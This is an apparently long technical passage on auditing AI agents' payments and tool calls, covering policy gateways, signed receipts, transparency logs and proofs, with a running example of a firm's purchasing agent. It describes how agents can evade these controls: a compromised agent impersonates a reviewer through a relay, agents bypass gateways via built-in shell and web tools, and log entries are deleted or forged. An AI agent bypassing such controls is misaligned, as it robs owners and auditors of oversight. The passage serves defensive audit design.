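which suggests that almost nothing is missing. But the method assumes that a payment missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. That is a bad assumption for a payment that somebody wanted to hide. If the agent paid through a third company and the harness did not log that route, the payment would be absent from both lists and the estimate would stay at 42.05.

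For the same reason, Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A second writer makes a log complete only for actions that have to pass through that writer. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a design with the same gap, in which the services an agent calls write the records. If the log is empty, the agent's owner cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. An IETF draft that Shaw quotes states that "no check of records can answer" this question.

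The firm can reduce the gap by limiting the agent's routes, either by taking away its other payment credentials or by requiring every call to pass through a gateway that somebody else runs. Bank statements help with checking payments, since the money has to leave some account, but only if the auditor knows about that account.

Zhao recommends naming a second writer in advance for every kind of action that matters, and routinely comparing its log with the agent's. For Ana's agent, the payment companies can be the second writer for payments, and the mail provider can be the second writer for emails. Documents have no second writer, because the document server belongs to the firm.

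Comparing the logs would not reveal a payment that the firm and the card company had agreed to leave out, because their logs would still match. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that a single false record from a service colluding with the agent's operator is undetectable, and suggests comparing the records of several services that took part in the same action. For a card payment, these might include the bank and the supplier. The payment server's log and the approval log would not count as two independent sources, because the card company runs both.

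## Routing every call through one gateway

So far, much of the auditor's work has come from combining records that several organisations wrote for their own purposes. If all of an agent's tool calls pass through one gateway, the gateway can apply the firm's whole payment policy, including the daily limit, and keep a single log. Gateway products for MCP already exist, and *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven, including AgentCore from Amazon Web Services.

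### One payment through the gateway

Suppose Ana's firm had put a gateway between its agents and the tool servers before 4 November. At 10:40, after the €6,000 bank transfer, the agent tries to make the €6,000 card payment that Ana has approved:

1. The harness sends the request to the gateway instead of the card server.
2. The gateway checks the harness's credentials and establishes that the purchasing agent is calling on Ana's behalf.
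3. It applies version 3 of the firm's policy. The supplier, the approval and the amount all pass, but the payment would bring the day's total to €12,000.
4. It writes a decision record containing the agent, Ana, the task, the supplier, the amount, the approval number, the policy version, the earlier total of €6,000 and the decision, *deny*.
5. It returns an error to the harness, and the card server never receives the request.

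For the 10:02 transfer, the gateway would have added €6,000 to the total, forwarded the call with its own credential and logged the server's reply. The payment servers also have to refuse calls that don't come from the gateway, because otherwise the harness could send the card payment directly to the card server.

| Gap in the running case | What the gateway changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
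| No server applies the daily limit | It keeps one total for both payment servers | It misses payments made by another route |
| The document server can't tell the firm's agents apart | It identifies the agent before forwarding the call | Entries from before the gateway stay ambiguous |
| The card log lacks the agent, approval number and policy version | Its own record has all three | The card company's log still lacks them |
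| The payment companies may hold an old supplier list | It checks every payment against one list | A company may still refuse a payment because of its old copy |
| Nothing links a payment to Ana's request | It logs one identifier for the whole task | The harness has to report the task correctly |
| Servers learn at different times that an agent has lost permission | It stops all new calls at once | It can't recall a payment already sent |

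To keep the daily total, the gateway has to find the amount in every payment call, but servers may use different field names and units. *AEGIS* (2026) describes an add-on for the ContextForge gateway. The add-on uses a language model to map each tool's parameters to common terms in advance. The policy doesn't cover calls to unmapped tools, and for payments it would be safer to refuse such calls.

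### Knowing who is calling

A gateway that handles every call can still keep a false log. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a group of clinical-research agents that could exchange messages only through a central relay. No agent managed to bypass the relay, but the relay accepted whatever sender name a message gave, so a compromised worker agent could pose as the reviewer. The log recorded the forged actions as genuine, and an investigator relying on it would have blamed the reviewer.

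Kumar and colleagues built a gateway for their company's scattered servers. It authenticates every caller through the company's single sign-on. People log in through a browser, or confirm on a second device if their machine has no browser. Automated programs use a service account's credentials. The servers behind the gateway keep their various login methods, and the gateway stores the tokens and keys they need and attaches the right one to each call.

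When an agent acts for a person, it exchanges its token for a signed one that identifies both. For Ana's agent, the central part would read:

```json
{ "sub": "ana", "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } }
```

Each additional agent in a delegation chain adds another level inside `act`. If a server accepts only a service account, the gateway first checks that the person may use that account, then logs both identities. The firm's document server could therefore keep its shared key, and the auditor could still find out which agent read an invoice, and for whom.

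*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ties each tool call to a recent message from the user. Ana's software signs every message with a secret key she shares with the gateway, and includes a one-time number and the time. The gateway rejects repeated messages and, by default, any whose time is more than five minutes off. Each tool call must then cite her latest verified message. An instruction hidden in an invoice might appear to come from Ana's manager, but it would lack the manager's signature. It could still lead the agent to misuse Ana's own authority, and only the limits on her permissions would contain the damage.

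### Where the policy and the keys are kept

The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so an agent under an attacker's control can't rewrite the gateway's rules. Those rules restrict which tools each role may use, who may receive a message, and how often an agent may call a tool. They don't add up sums of money, so they would not have stopped the 10:40 payment.

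Kumar and colleagues' gateway wouldn't have stopped it either. It checks whether a caller may use a tool and leaves more detailed checks to the server behind it. This works well for a mail server, which has a record of who owns each mailbox, but not for the daily limit.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a gateway that could hold such a total. The firm signs a *mandate*, a document that specifies exactly what an agent may do. For Ana's agent, the main part might read:

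```json
{
  "principal": "anas-firm",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent",
  "valid": "2026-11-04",
  "grants": [{
    "tools": "supplier-payments",
    "supplier": ["S-114", "S-127", "S-131"],
    "amount_eur": { "max": 7000 },
    "oversight": "confirm",
    "quota": { "total_eur": 10000 }
  }]
}
```

The gateway checks the signature and every condition, and denies anything the mandate doesn't cover. "Confirm" means the gateway holds the call until a person approves it. No language model takes part in the decision. The log records which mandate applied and the result of each test, so an auditor can see why a payment passed.

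The quota belongs to a grant for one tool or family of tools, and Racioppi's definition doesn't specify whether a family can span two servers. If it can't, and the firm gives each payment server its own €10,000 quota, the agent can again spend €20,000 a day. Racioppi also lists how delegation affects quotas as an unsolved design question.

The confirmation step shouldn't replace the approvals that the payment companies' authorisation servers record, because a click on the firm's own console is no better evidence than a click in the harness.

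Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, go further in separating the policy from whoever runs the machine. Their system, Omega, puts the agents, policy engine and log inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud company that hosts it. Agents have no network access of their own, so every call has to go through the policy engine. Omega's policies can limit the size of a single payment and the number of calls, but its policy language has no running total of amounts.

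### What the tests measured

The delay seems small enough for payments. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls for Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that is not the same system as the AEGIS add-on. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. It covers extracting the call's content in the agent's software, a round trip to the checking service, a risk scan and the policy decision. Models typically take 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

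The figure is weak evidence of how a gateway performs with many simultaneous callers, and it excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval. In related tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had chosen and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It recorded which program made each call more reliably than it recorded the full delegation chain.

The system that Shaw tested saves each decision before answering. It handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The rate is limited because entries in a hash chain must be added one at a time. Even this rate, measured on a laptop, would allow about five million decisions a day, which is far more than Ana's firm needs, but a large payment company might have to divide its log.

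Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight each refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that the set-up almost guaranteed this, because the policy denied the dangerous tools to the kind of user making the requests. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to the gateway.

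In a further test with simulated banking tasks, the gateway used a strict payee list and blocked all seven payments and account changes that attackers had induced, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Ana's firm would face the same inconvenience whenever it bought from a supplier that wasn't yet on its list.

Omega's policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model needed for a response. Its policies stopped all five kinds of attack tested, which had succeeded at least 90% of the time without them. For one kind, the defence relied on the user to refuse a confirmation request. The tests used a prototype that lacked two of the design's protections, trusted boot and the hardware barrier between agents and the policy engine.

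| Design | What exists | What the tests measured | Who must be trusted | Can an outsider check the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandato, by Racioppi | Model, architecture and detailed specification; software under construction | Nothing yet; a plan for measuring delay, completeness and the cost of checking | The gateway's operator until an outside timestamp covers the entry | By design, for changes after a timestamp |
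| Enterprise gateway, by Kumar and colleagues | A system in use with dozens of servers | No figures for delay or completeness | The company that runs it, and its login system | The paper describes no way to do so |
| aiAuthZ, by Kodathala | Published software | Attacks blocked and time per decision | The gateway's operator, who holds every user's key | Only if somebody else keeps the log's latest hash |
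| Omega, by Bodea and colleagues | A prototype without all its protections | Attacks blocked, delay and use of computing resources | The hardware makers and the authors of Omega's own software | Yes, by design, through the hardware's signed report |

In aiAuthZ, Ana and the gateway share a key, so the gateway could forge a message from her. Her signature is useful to the gateway's operator, but it wouldn't convince a court that doubted the operator. Kodathala suggests giving each user a private key instead, which would require more key management and add some delay.

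The signed report from Omega's hardware is a form of attestation that lets an auditor check, without trusting the cloud company, that a genuine copy of Omega wrote the log. Bodea and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that this checking procedure is secure, assuming the hardware works correctly. The proof doesn't cover what an outside tool server did with a call.

### When the log is complete

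Racioppi argues that a gateway's log is complete by design because every call has to pass through the gateway. Guda and colleagues prove a version of this claim for their own system, showing that the log contains a completion entry for a tool call exactly when the call has passed all the required checks. The proof assumes that no call can reach a tool by another path, so it covers only the calls the system receives and doesn't show that there were no others.

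Agents can bypass the gateway in many ways. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, other credentials, direct calls from program code, commands that start new processes, and background programs. Kodathala tested two harnesses that still had their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web, and found that the model used these tools to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway.

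Kodathala proposes three remedies. The weakest is a program that inspects the harness's settings and warns about overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps every password and key on the gateway, so a direct call has no credentials. This last remedy matters most for payments, since a card server should refuse a caller that has no token.

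*ZeroGate* recommends testing the restriction in practice. The firm should use the agent's actual credentials to try to send a small payment straight to the card server, which should refuse it. The firm should then stop the gateway and check that no other program can make a payment. *ZeroGate* acknowledges that its research prototype would fail against an attacker who held its token. The auditor should arrange these tests several times during the period under review, because a test in October cannot detect a key created in November.

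People can also bypass the gateway. If an employee uses the firm's account to pay €3,000 directly through the card server, the gateway's total will be €3,000 too low, and the gateway may let the agent exceed the daily limit. To find such payments, the auditor can ask both payment companies for a list of every credential they issued to the firm and compare the companies' payment logs with the gateway's.

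### When an outside company will not cooperate

In Racioppi's design, the gateway and each server authenticate each other with certificates, and the server rejects any other caller. Racioppi also says that servers need no modification, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The firm can configure its own document server this way, but it can't force a payment company to do the same. A payment company with thousands of customers may not want to maintain a special rule for each one.

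*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in use that connects an agent to Google's mail, calendar and file servers. The system can check a server's signed statement before using the server, but Google publishes none in the required format, so all the checks take place on the customer's side. The customer lists the tools that the agent may use, and the software blocks and logs a request for any other tool, such as one that deletes every message, before the request reaches Google.

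The gateway protects the customer from a misled agent. It doesn't stop a second program with its own Google login from bypassing it, and it doesn't help an auditor rule out such a program. If a payment company refuses to restrict the firm's connections, the firm can still keep the only credentials on the gateway, but the auditor then has to rely more heavily on the payment company's own log and list of credentials.

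Even when a server cooperates, the gateway records only what it sent and what the server replied, not whether the money moved. If the connection breaks after the gateway forwards a €6,000 payment, its log won't show whether the supplier received the money. The gateway should keep the €6,000 in the day's total until the payment server or the bank confirms that the payment failed; otherwise a retry could take the firm over its limit. The gateway's log therefore still has to be checked against the payment server's or the bank's records.

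### One operator, one log

If Ana's firm runs the gateway, the gateway's log is better organised than the harness's, but the same firm writes both, so Zhao would not accept it as an independent record. The firm could still rewrite the hash chain or delete entries from the end. In a short test, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found that its own signed log did not reveal when the latest entries had been deleted.

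Regular checkpoints sent to the auditor would expose such changes. If each checkpoint also contained the number of entries, the auditor could report how many were missing even if the firm withheld the whole log.

Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed, and in Shaw's tests there could be several hundred of them at a time. Racioppi suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or a second party that also signs the entries. Since Ana's firm makes few payments, it could send a checkpoint to the auditor or a transparency log after each payment.

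Checkpoints don't help if the gateway forwards a payment and never logs it. An outside operator would have less reason to hide payments for the firm, but it would see all the firm's purchases and might have interests of its own. Alternatively, hardware like Omega's would prevent the operator from secretly replacing the gateway with a version that skips entries. The operator could still switch the machine off or refuse to hand over the log, so the auditor still needs the payment companies' logs.

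### What happens when the gateway fails

If every payment needs the gateway, a fault there stops all payments. The firm can either accept this or let calls through unchecked until the gateway recovers. Shaw's system offers both settings and by default lets calls through, leaving a marker in a file on the caller's side. When the system was set to block calls instead, Shaw found no call that ran without a recorded approval, even when the database, the cache or the decision service crashed. Ana's firm should choose to block calls for payments, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a forbidden one.

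Running several copies of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage, but they must share their counters. Kodathala warns that copies without a shared store could accept the same message twice.

The gateway is also an attractive target because it may hold the credentials for every server. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with them. The payment companies should also keep enforcing the €7,000 limit and requiring Ana's approval on her phone. An intruder who took over the gateway would then still need her approval for each payment, but could bypass the daily limit, which only the gateway applies.

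The combined log also puts personal and business data in one place. Agents shouldn't be able to read it. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* recommends this restriction after finding that every agent could read the relay's log. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the content of each entry and can later erase that content without breaking the hash chain. After erasure, an auditor could still confirm that a decision took place and what its result was, but could no longer re-run it.

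## Signed receipts and shared logs across organisations

A gateway gives the auditor one log, but somebody has to run it, and an outside payment company may not agree to accept calls only from the gateway. Alternatively, each server can keep its own log and issue receipts, which are authenticated statements that a particular action or decision took place. If the bank-transfer server and the card server issued receipts in the same format, the auditor of Ana's firm could check both with the same software, without learning how each company organises its log.

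### How a server issues a receipt

*Notarized Agents* describes a protocol for this, called Sello. The server that receives the agent's call signs the receipt, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge one without the server's key. The receipt is for the agent's owner, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, which here is Ana's firm. The €6,000 card payment of 4 November would produce a receipt as follows:

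1. The harness sends the payment call with its access token. The token contains the firm's public encryption key. The authorisation server has signed the token, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The card server checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes down the type of action, the time, hashes of the request and the reply, and whether the result was a success, an error or a denial.
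4. It encrypts these contents with the firm's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and submits it to a public log.
6. The log returns a proof that it has added the receipt.

To find the receipt later, the firm computes the hash of its token and searches the log for entries with that hash. It checks the log's proof, looks up the card server's public key in a shared registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents. The firm can do this without asking the card company any questions, even if the agent no longer exists.

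Outsiders can read the log but not the contents of the receipts. They can still see which server signed each receipt and which receipts share a token hash, so they could count the calls an unnamed customer made to the card company. Anyone who obtained the token itself could find all its receipts.

A receipt takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, the server took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check it. The test used a mock log inside the same program, so these times exclude sending the receipt to a real log. A server can send it after answering the agent, which keeps payments fast, but a crash in between could leave a payment without a receipt.

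Ana's auditor couldn't add up the day's payments from the basic receipts alone, because each one contains a hash of the request instead of the amount. Either the firm would have to supply the original requests, or the servers would have to put the amounts in the receipts' optional fields.

The encryption also makes an audit harder, because the auditor would depend on the audited firm to decrypt the receipts. Sello protects an owner who distrusts the company running the agent, but Ana's firm both owns and runs its agent. *Notarized Agents* suggests a future version that also encrypts each receipt for a regulator, and the same could be done for an auditor. Until then, the auditor could ask the authorisation servers for the hashes of the firm's tokens and count the matching receipts in the log. If the log held 41 and the firm decrypted only 38, the auditor would know that three were missing.

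### Proving that a log contains an entry

A transparency log lets someone check a single entry without downloading the others. It does this with a Merkle tree, in which the log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. With four receipts whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the log computes

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

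Suppose the card payment's receipt is the third in the log. To prove that it is there, the operator sends the auditor $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, which make up the inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the receipt to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and combines that with $h_{12}$ to get the root. If the result matches the log's signed root, the receipt is in the log.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, so the proof takes up

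$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}.$$

The signed root and the entry's position add a little more. Downloading the whole log would take about 490 megabytes if every entry were a Sello receipt.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) defines the other safeguards. The operator regularly signs the root and the number of entries together, producing a signed tree head that serves as a checkpoint. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with all the entries of an earlier one, so the operator hasn't rewritten those entries.

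A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the firm and the other to the auditor. Each would pass its own checks. A monitor collects and compares tree heads. Two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. A witness is a third party that adds its own signature to a tree head after seeing the log in that state. Hood's draft leaves the detailed rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version.

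The log in Hood's draft records when a platform creates, suspends or withdraws an agent, not what the agent does with its tools. It could show whether the purchasing agent was suspended on 4 November, but not whether the agent paid anyone.

### SCITT and its profile for agents

The IETF has a general architecture for such logs called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An *issuer* signs a statement. A *transparency service* adds it to a log and returns proof of registration. A *relying party*, such as an auditor, checks the statement and the proof. The vocabulary is confusing because SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", while the receipt that the card server signs in Sello would be a "signed statement" in SCITT.

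SCITT's existing profiles mostly cover supply chains, and *Notarized Agents* found no working-group draft that applied SCITT to agents' tool calls. Emirdag (2026) proposes a profile for these calls in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*. The April 2026 version is an individual draft and a work in progress that expires on 15 October 2026.

Emirdag's profile requires exactly one record for every "material action", which includes payments, contracts, access to regulated data and decisions that affect a person's rights. The record identifies the agent and its operator, lists the policies that applied, and contains hashes of the input, the outcome and each tool call. An independent "evidence custodian" runs the log.

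However, the agent's operator issues the records, so Ana's firm would write and sign the one for the card payment. The custodian could prove that the firm registered the record and hasn't changed it since, but not that the firm registered every payment. Emirdag wants omissions to be detectable and gives the records sequence numbers, but a payment that never received a number would leave no gap. Zhao's argument about logs written by the audited party therefore still applies, whereas a second party writes Sello's receipts.

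### Why a shared secret does not convince an outsider

Some designs authenticate receipts more cheaply. In Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the harness makes each tool call and computes a tag for the receipt with HMAC, the keyed hash function:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \text{receipt fields})$$

The model never sees the key $k$, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that the harness didn't make. In a test with 1,800 constructed responses, checking receipts exposed 94.2% of the references to invented tool calls and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. It is a good way to warn Ana that her agent has made something up.

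Such a tag would not convince her auditor, because checking a tag requires the same key as creating one, so everyone who can check receipts can also forge them. If the firm and the card company shared $k$ and disagreed about a payment, the auditor couldn't tell which of them had written the receipt, and giving the auditor $k$ would let the auditor forge receipts too.

With a public-key signature, anyone can check the receipt, but only the card company can create it. If the company later denied issuing the receipt, it would have to claim that someone had stolen its key.

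A tag or signature also protects only the fields that go into it. The tag in the sample receipt covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore change "3 emails" to "5 emails" and the tag would still match, although Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate a receipt. The hash of the output would reveal the change only if somebody had kept the output.

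### Valid signatures on contradictory receipts

Zhou (2026) describes CATP, a system for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It intercepts each tool call, applies a policy, saves the decision to a hash-chained log and only then lets the call proceed. It can later issue a receipt for any saved decision, signed using public-key cryptography.

Issuing a receipt took a median of 183.6 milliseconds and verifying one took 174.4 milliseconds, over 100 runs each. These times include starting the program, so they are not comparable with Sello's, which cover little more than the cryptography. The receipt takes up 977 bytes, but the verifier also needs:

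- the signer's public key, from a source other than the receipt
- an export of that day's log up to the decision, with the full action as CATP recorded it
- the policy text, to check which policy CATP applied

The export was 978 bytes in the test. It would be larger for a decision made late on a busy day, because it includes the earlier entries.

Zhou then deliberately signed receipts that contradicted their own evidence. For example, one had a valid signature and cited a valid log, but its decision differed from the one in the log entry. CATP's verifier accepted five such receipts, each with a wrong decision, tool, reason, rule or time, because it never compared these fields with the log entry. After Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier rejected all five. An auditor who only checks signatures would also accept these receipts.

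Information can also disappear before anyone signs it. CATP's software for Codex joins the parts of a command with spaces, so the single argument "a b" and the two arguments "a" and "b" produce the same record, although the commands do different things. If a payment server dropped the currency in a similar way, one receipt could fit both €6,000 and $6,000, and no later check could distinguish them.

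CATP runs on the same machine as the agent and signs with a key kept there. Its receipts are therefore statements by whoever runs the agent, and Zhou does not claim that they prove a tool ran. As is common with such logs, someone can also delete entries made after the last checkpoint without being noticed. With a checkpoint at entry 400 of 600, Zhou could delete the last 50 entries unnoticed, but deleting the last 250, which included the checkpointed entry, failed the check.

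### Evidence bundles for messages between organisations

A receipt may be hard to check years later if the log's operator has closed or the relevant key is no longer online. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a scheme in which the parties save an evidence bundle for each message, which a verifier can check without contacting anyone. In the paper's example, a doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders a scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to an insurer.

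| Evidence in the bundle | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | Whether anyone received it |
| Inclusion proof and signed tree head | The log contains the message | Whether the receiver accepted it |
| Witness's signature | A witness endorsed that state of the log | Whether everyone sees the same log |
| Consistency proof | The later log continues the earlier one | Whether the operator and the witness colluded |
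| Delegation chain | The sender had authority to act for someone else | Whether anyone completed the work |
| Receiver's admission receipt | The receiver accepted the message for processing | Whether the processing succeeded |

A *policy profile* is the verifier's list of which of these checks a bundle must pass. It is separate from the rule that authorised the action. The prototype has one profile with every main requirement and four that each relax one. The admission receipt has its own setting. The parties should agree on the profile beforehand, because a bundle that passes a weaker profile may lack evidence they promised to keep.

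Alshammari and Bahsi generated 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented cases. In a separate test, the strictest profile rejected all 17 damaged or incomplete bundles. The verifier also rejected 240 of 250 combinations that put genuine evidence in the wrong place, such as a witness's signature for a different tree head. The other ten used a delegation chain from another message and passed only under the profile that does not check delegation.

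In a more worrying failure, an insurance claim relied on one scan result. The researchers substituted another genuine result for the same patient's case and examination, and the verifier accepted it every time. The claim identified the result by a label, but the signed message did not tie that label to a particular result. In the corrected version, the sender signs a reference that includes the result's hash and log position. With this change, the verifier rejected every substitution.

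Ana's approvals for two equal payments to the same supplier could be swapped in the same way, so the card server should include the approval number, which it currently omits, in what it signs.

Tests of the admission receipt showed why the log alone can't prove that a message was accepted. In ten cases, the receiver refused a message after the log had recorded it. An auditor who relied on the inclusion proof would have counted all ten as accepted.

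Checking a claim under the strictest profile took a median of 930 milliseconds, or 352 milliseconds without the check that reads the whole history of witnessed tree heads. That history had 1,200 records, and longer ones take more time. About a second per payment would be acceptable in an audit. However, the tests provide little information about how independent the evidence is, because the log and the witness ran in the same process under one administrator, though with separate keys.

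### Keeping the contents secret

Evidence shared with outsiders can expose information about suppliers, prices and staff. The simplest protection is to replace the content with a hash. Emirdag's profile lets an operator remove a field before signing if the operator records the field's name, the hash of the original value, the rule that required the removal, and the time.

Supplier names are as easy to guess from their hashes as payments are. Sello encrypts the hashes along with the rest of the receipt, so only the holder of the firm's private key can test guesses against them.

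Both methods eventually require someone to reveal the facts to the person checking the rule. A zero-knowledge proof does not. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply the idea to authorisation. They divide the information about a request into a public part $x$ and a private part $w$, and define a relation

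$$R(x, w) = 1$$

that holds only if $w$ belongs to the agent and request identified in $x$ and satisfies the policy. The public part contains an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its circumstances, the policy version, a one-time number and the time. The private part contains the agent's secret, the full request and any confidential facts. The agent's software uses both parts to compute a proof, and the verifier checks the proof with $x$ alone.

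For the payment to S-127, the firm might prove that the supplier was on its list and the amount was at most €7,000 without disclosing the list, the supplier or the amount. The prototype did not handle payments, and it covers only part of the design:

| What the proof should establish | State of the prototype |
|---|---|
| It belongs to one agent | Implemented |
| It belongs to one request | Implemented for a plan as a whole, without separate fields for action and resource |
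| Confidential facts stay hidden | Implemented |
| Nobody can use it twice | Implemented in the gateway, outside the proof |
| It applies to one version of the policy | Partly implemented: the policy is built in, but the proof has no version number |
| It applies to the circumstances of the request | Not implemented |
| The agent carried out the request it describes | Not implemented |

Creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309. Both figures include starting the program, which probably accounts for most of the checking time. For CATP's optional proof, which is of the same type but has 25 times as many constraints, Zhou measured less than a millisecond for the check alone.

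The prototype's policy is part of the proof program, so changing the policy's logic means rebuilding that program. This type of proof also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from the setup could forge proofs. No independent expert has audited the prototype's circuit, the set of equations that encodes the policy. A mistyped limit would be harder to notice with a proof than with a re-run, because the auditor would never see the amount.

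### Evidence of permission and evidence of payment

A valid proof shows that a particular request met the policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that it doesn't show what the agent did next:

$$\text{Verify}(x, \pi) = 1 \;\not\Rightarrow\; q_{\text{executed}} = q_{\text{authorised}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the proof and $q$ is the request. The agent's software computes the proof before the action, so the proof can't depend on anything that happens afterwards. The agent could obtain a proof for €6,000 to S-131 and then ask the card server for €6,500. The circumstances could also change between the check and the payment.

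The card server could catch the first problem by hashing the call it received and comparing the result with the hash in the proof, but this would not prove that the payment took place. CATP's receipts don't prove it either, because CATP issues them for decisions, and a permitted call may fail or never start.

A Sello receipt is better evidence of execution, since the server writes it after acting. But if the bank rejected the order an hour later, the receipt would still record a success, so the auditor would also need the bank's record.

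### Missing receipts

Suppose the log contains 20 receipts for one of the firm's tokens and the log's operator returns only ten. Each of the ten has a valid inclusion proof, and none of them shows that the other ten exist. An owner can miss receipts even if everyone is honest. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log for software signatures, which may not support searches by token hash unless somebody builds an additional index. The owner may also search one log when the server used another.

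*Notarized Agents* proposes three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a certain entry. The owner could download and search the whole log, which seems manageable for an audit at 490 megabytes per million receipts. Or each server could submit its receipts to several logs, so that no single operator could hide them. Sello's current version includes none of these guarantees.

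Signed receipts and shared logs wouldn't help if the server never issued a receipt. *Notarized Agents* sketches a scheme in which chosen servers issue a short receipt every few seconds, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap in the receipts is suspicious. This might expose a blocked connection, but the agent could still pay through a server outside the chosen group, so the auditor would still have to compare the receipts with the bank statements.

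### False receipts and stolen keys

A card company could sign a receipt for a payment it never sent to the bank, or sign an old event again. Sello counts receipts as one event if they have the same server, token, action type, time to the second, request hash and reply hash. A server could avoid this rule by changing the time. The rule would also count two genuine payments as one if their requests and replies were identical and they happened in the same second. Putting a payment number in every reply would keep them apart.

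A thief with the company's signing key could do the same and date the receipts to before the theft. To decide whether a withdrawn key was still valid, Sello therefore uses the time at which the log added the entry and ignores the date in the receipt. Suppose someone steals the card company's key on 10 November and the company withdraws it on 12 November. A forged receipt dated 4 November fails if the log adds it on 13 November but passes if the log adds it on 11 November, although the auditor might notice that it arrived a week late.

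The company could set the withdrawal time back to 10 November. This would invalidate the forgeries, but also every genuine receipt from those two days, which the company would have to reissue with a new key. Genuine receipts that had not yet reached the log when the company withdrew the key would also fail.

### Keys and policies that go missing

Most organisations change their signing keys regularly, so an auditor in 2029 will need the keys of 2026. Alshammari and Bahsi recommend giving each new key its own identifier and keeping:

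- the old public keys, with the dates between which each was valid
- dated records of who held each key and what it could sign
- records of withdrawn keys, including any period in which a thief may have used them
- the policy version and the verifier's profile that applied to each message

Their prototype stores a copy of the public keys with the evidence but doesn't check whether a key was still valid at the time. Emirdag would require operators to change keys at least once a year and record every change in the log itself, so the auditor would have a dated history of the keys.

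If Ana's firm lost the private key that decrypts its Sello receipts, nobody could read the old ones. The firm would also need the hash of every token its agent had used, because Sello has no other way to find the receipts. It should save each hash when it receives the token, since tokens expire quickly and are unsafe to keep.

### Who would issue receipts

*Notarized Agents* puts adoption at zero in 2026. Issuing receipts costs a server operator money and creates evidence that customers could use against the operator, while the benefits go mainly to the customers.

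The paper may slightly underrate existing systems. It lists seven other receipt projects and concludes that the receiving server doesn't sign in any of them. Yet it also reports that one of them, the MCP middleware Signet, has added a feature that lets the MCP server sign responses with its own key. Signet lacks the public log and the separate encryption key, but its server-side signature is the part Ana's auditor needs most.

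*Notarized Agents* suggests three ways that servers might be brought to issue receipts. Regulators could require them, and the paper points to the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, although these would probably not cover payments to suppliers. Payment networks for agents could refuse to settle a transaction without a receipt, which would work faster than regulation because server operators want to be paid. Customers could also pay more for servers that issue receipts.

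Ana's firm could ask for receipts in its contracts with the two payment companies, just as it could ask for better log entries. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get them. If only the bank-transfer company agreed, the auditor could use a receipt to check that company's €6,000 payment of 4 November, but would still have to request the card company's log to find the other €6,000.
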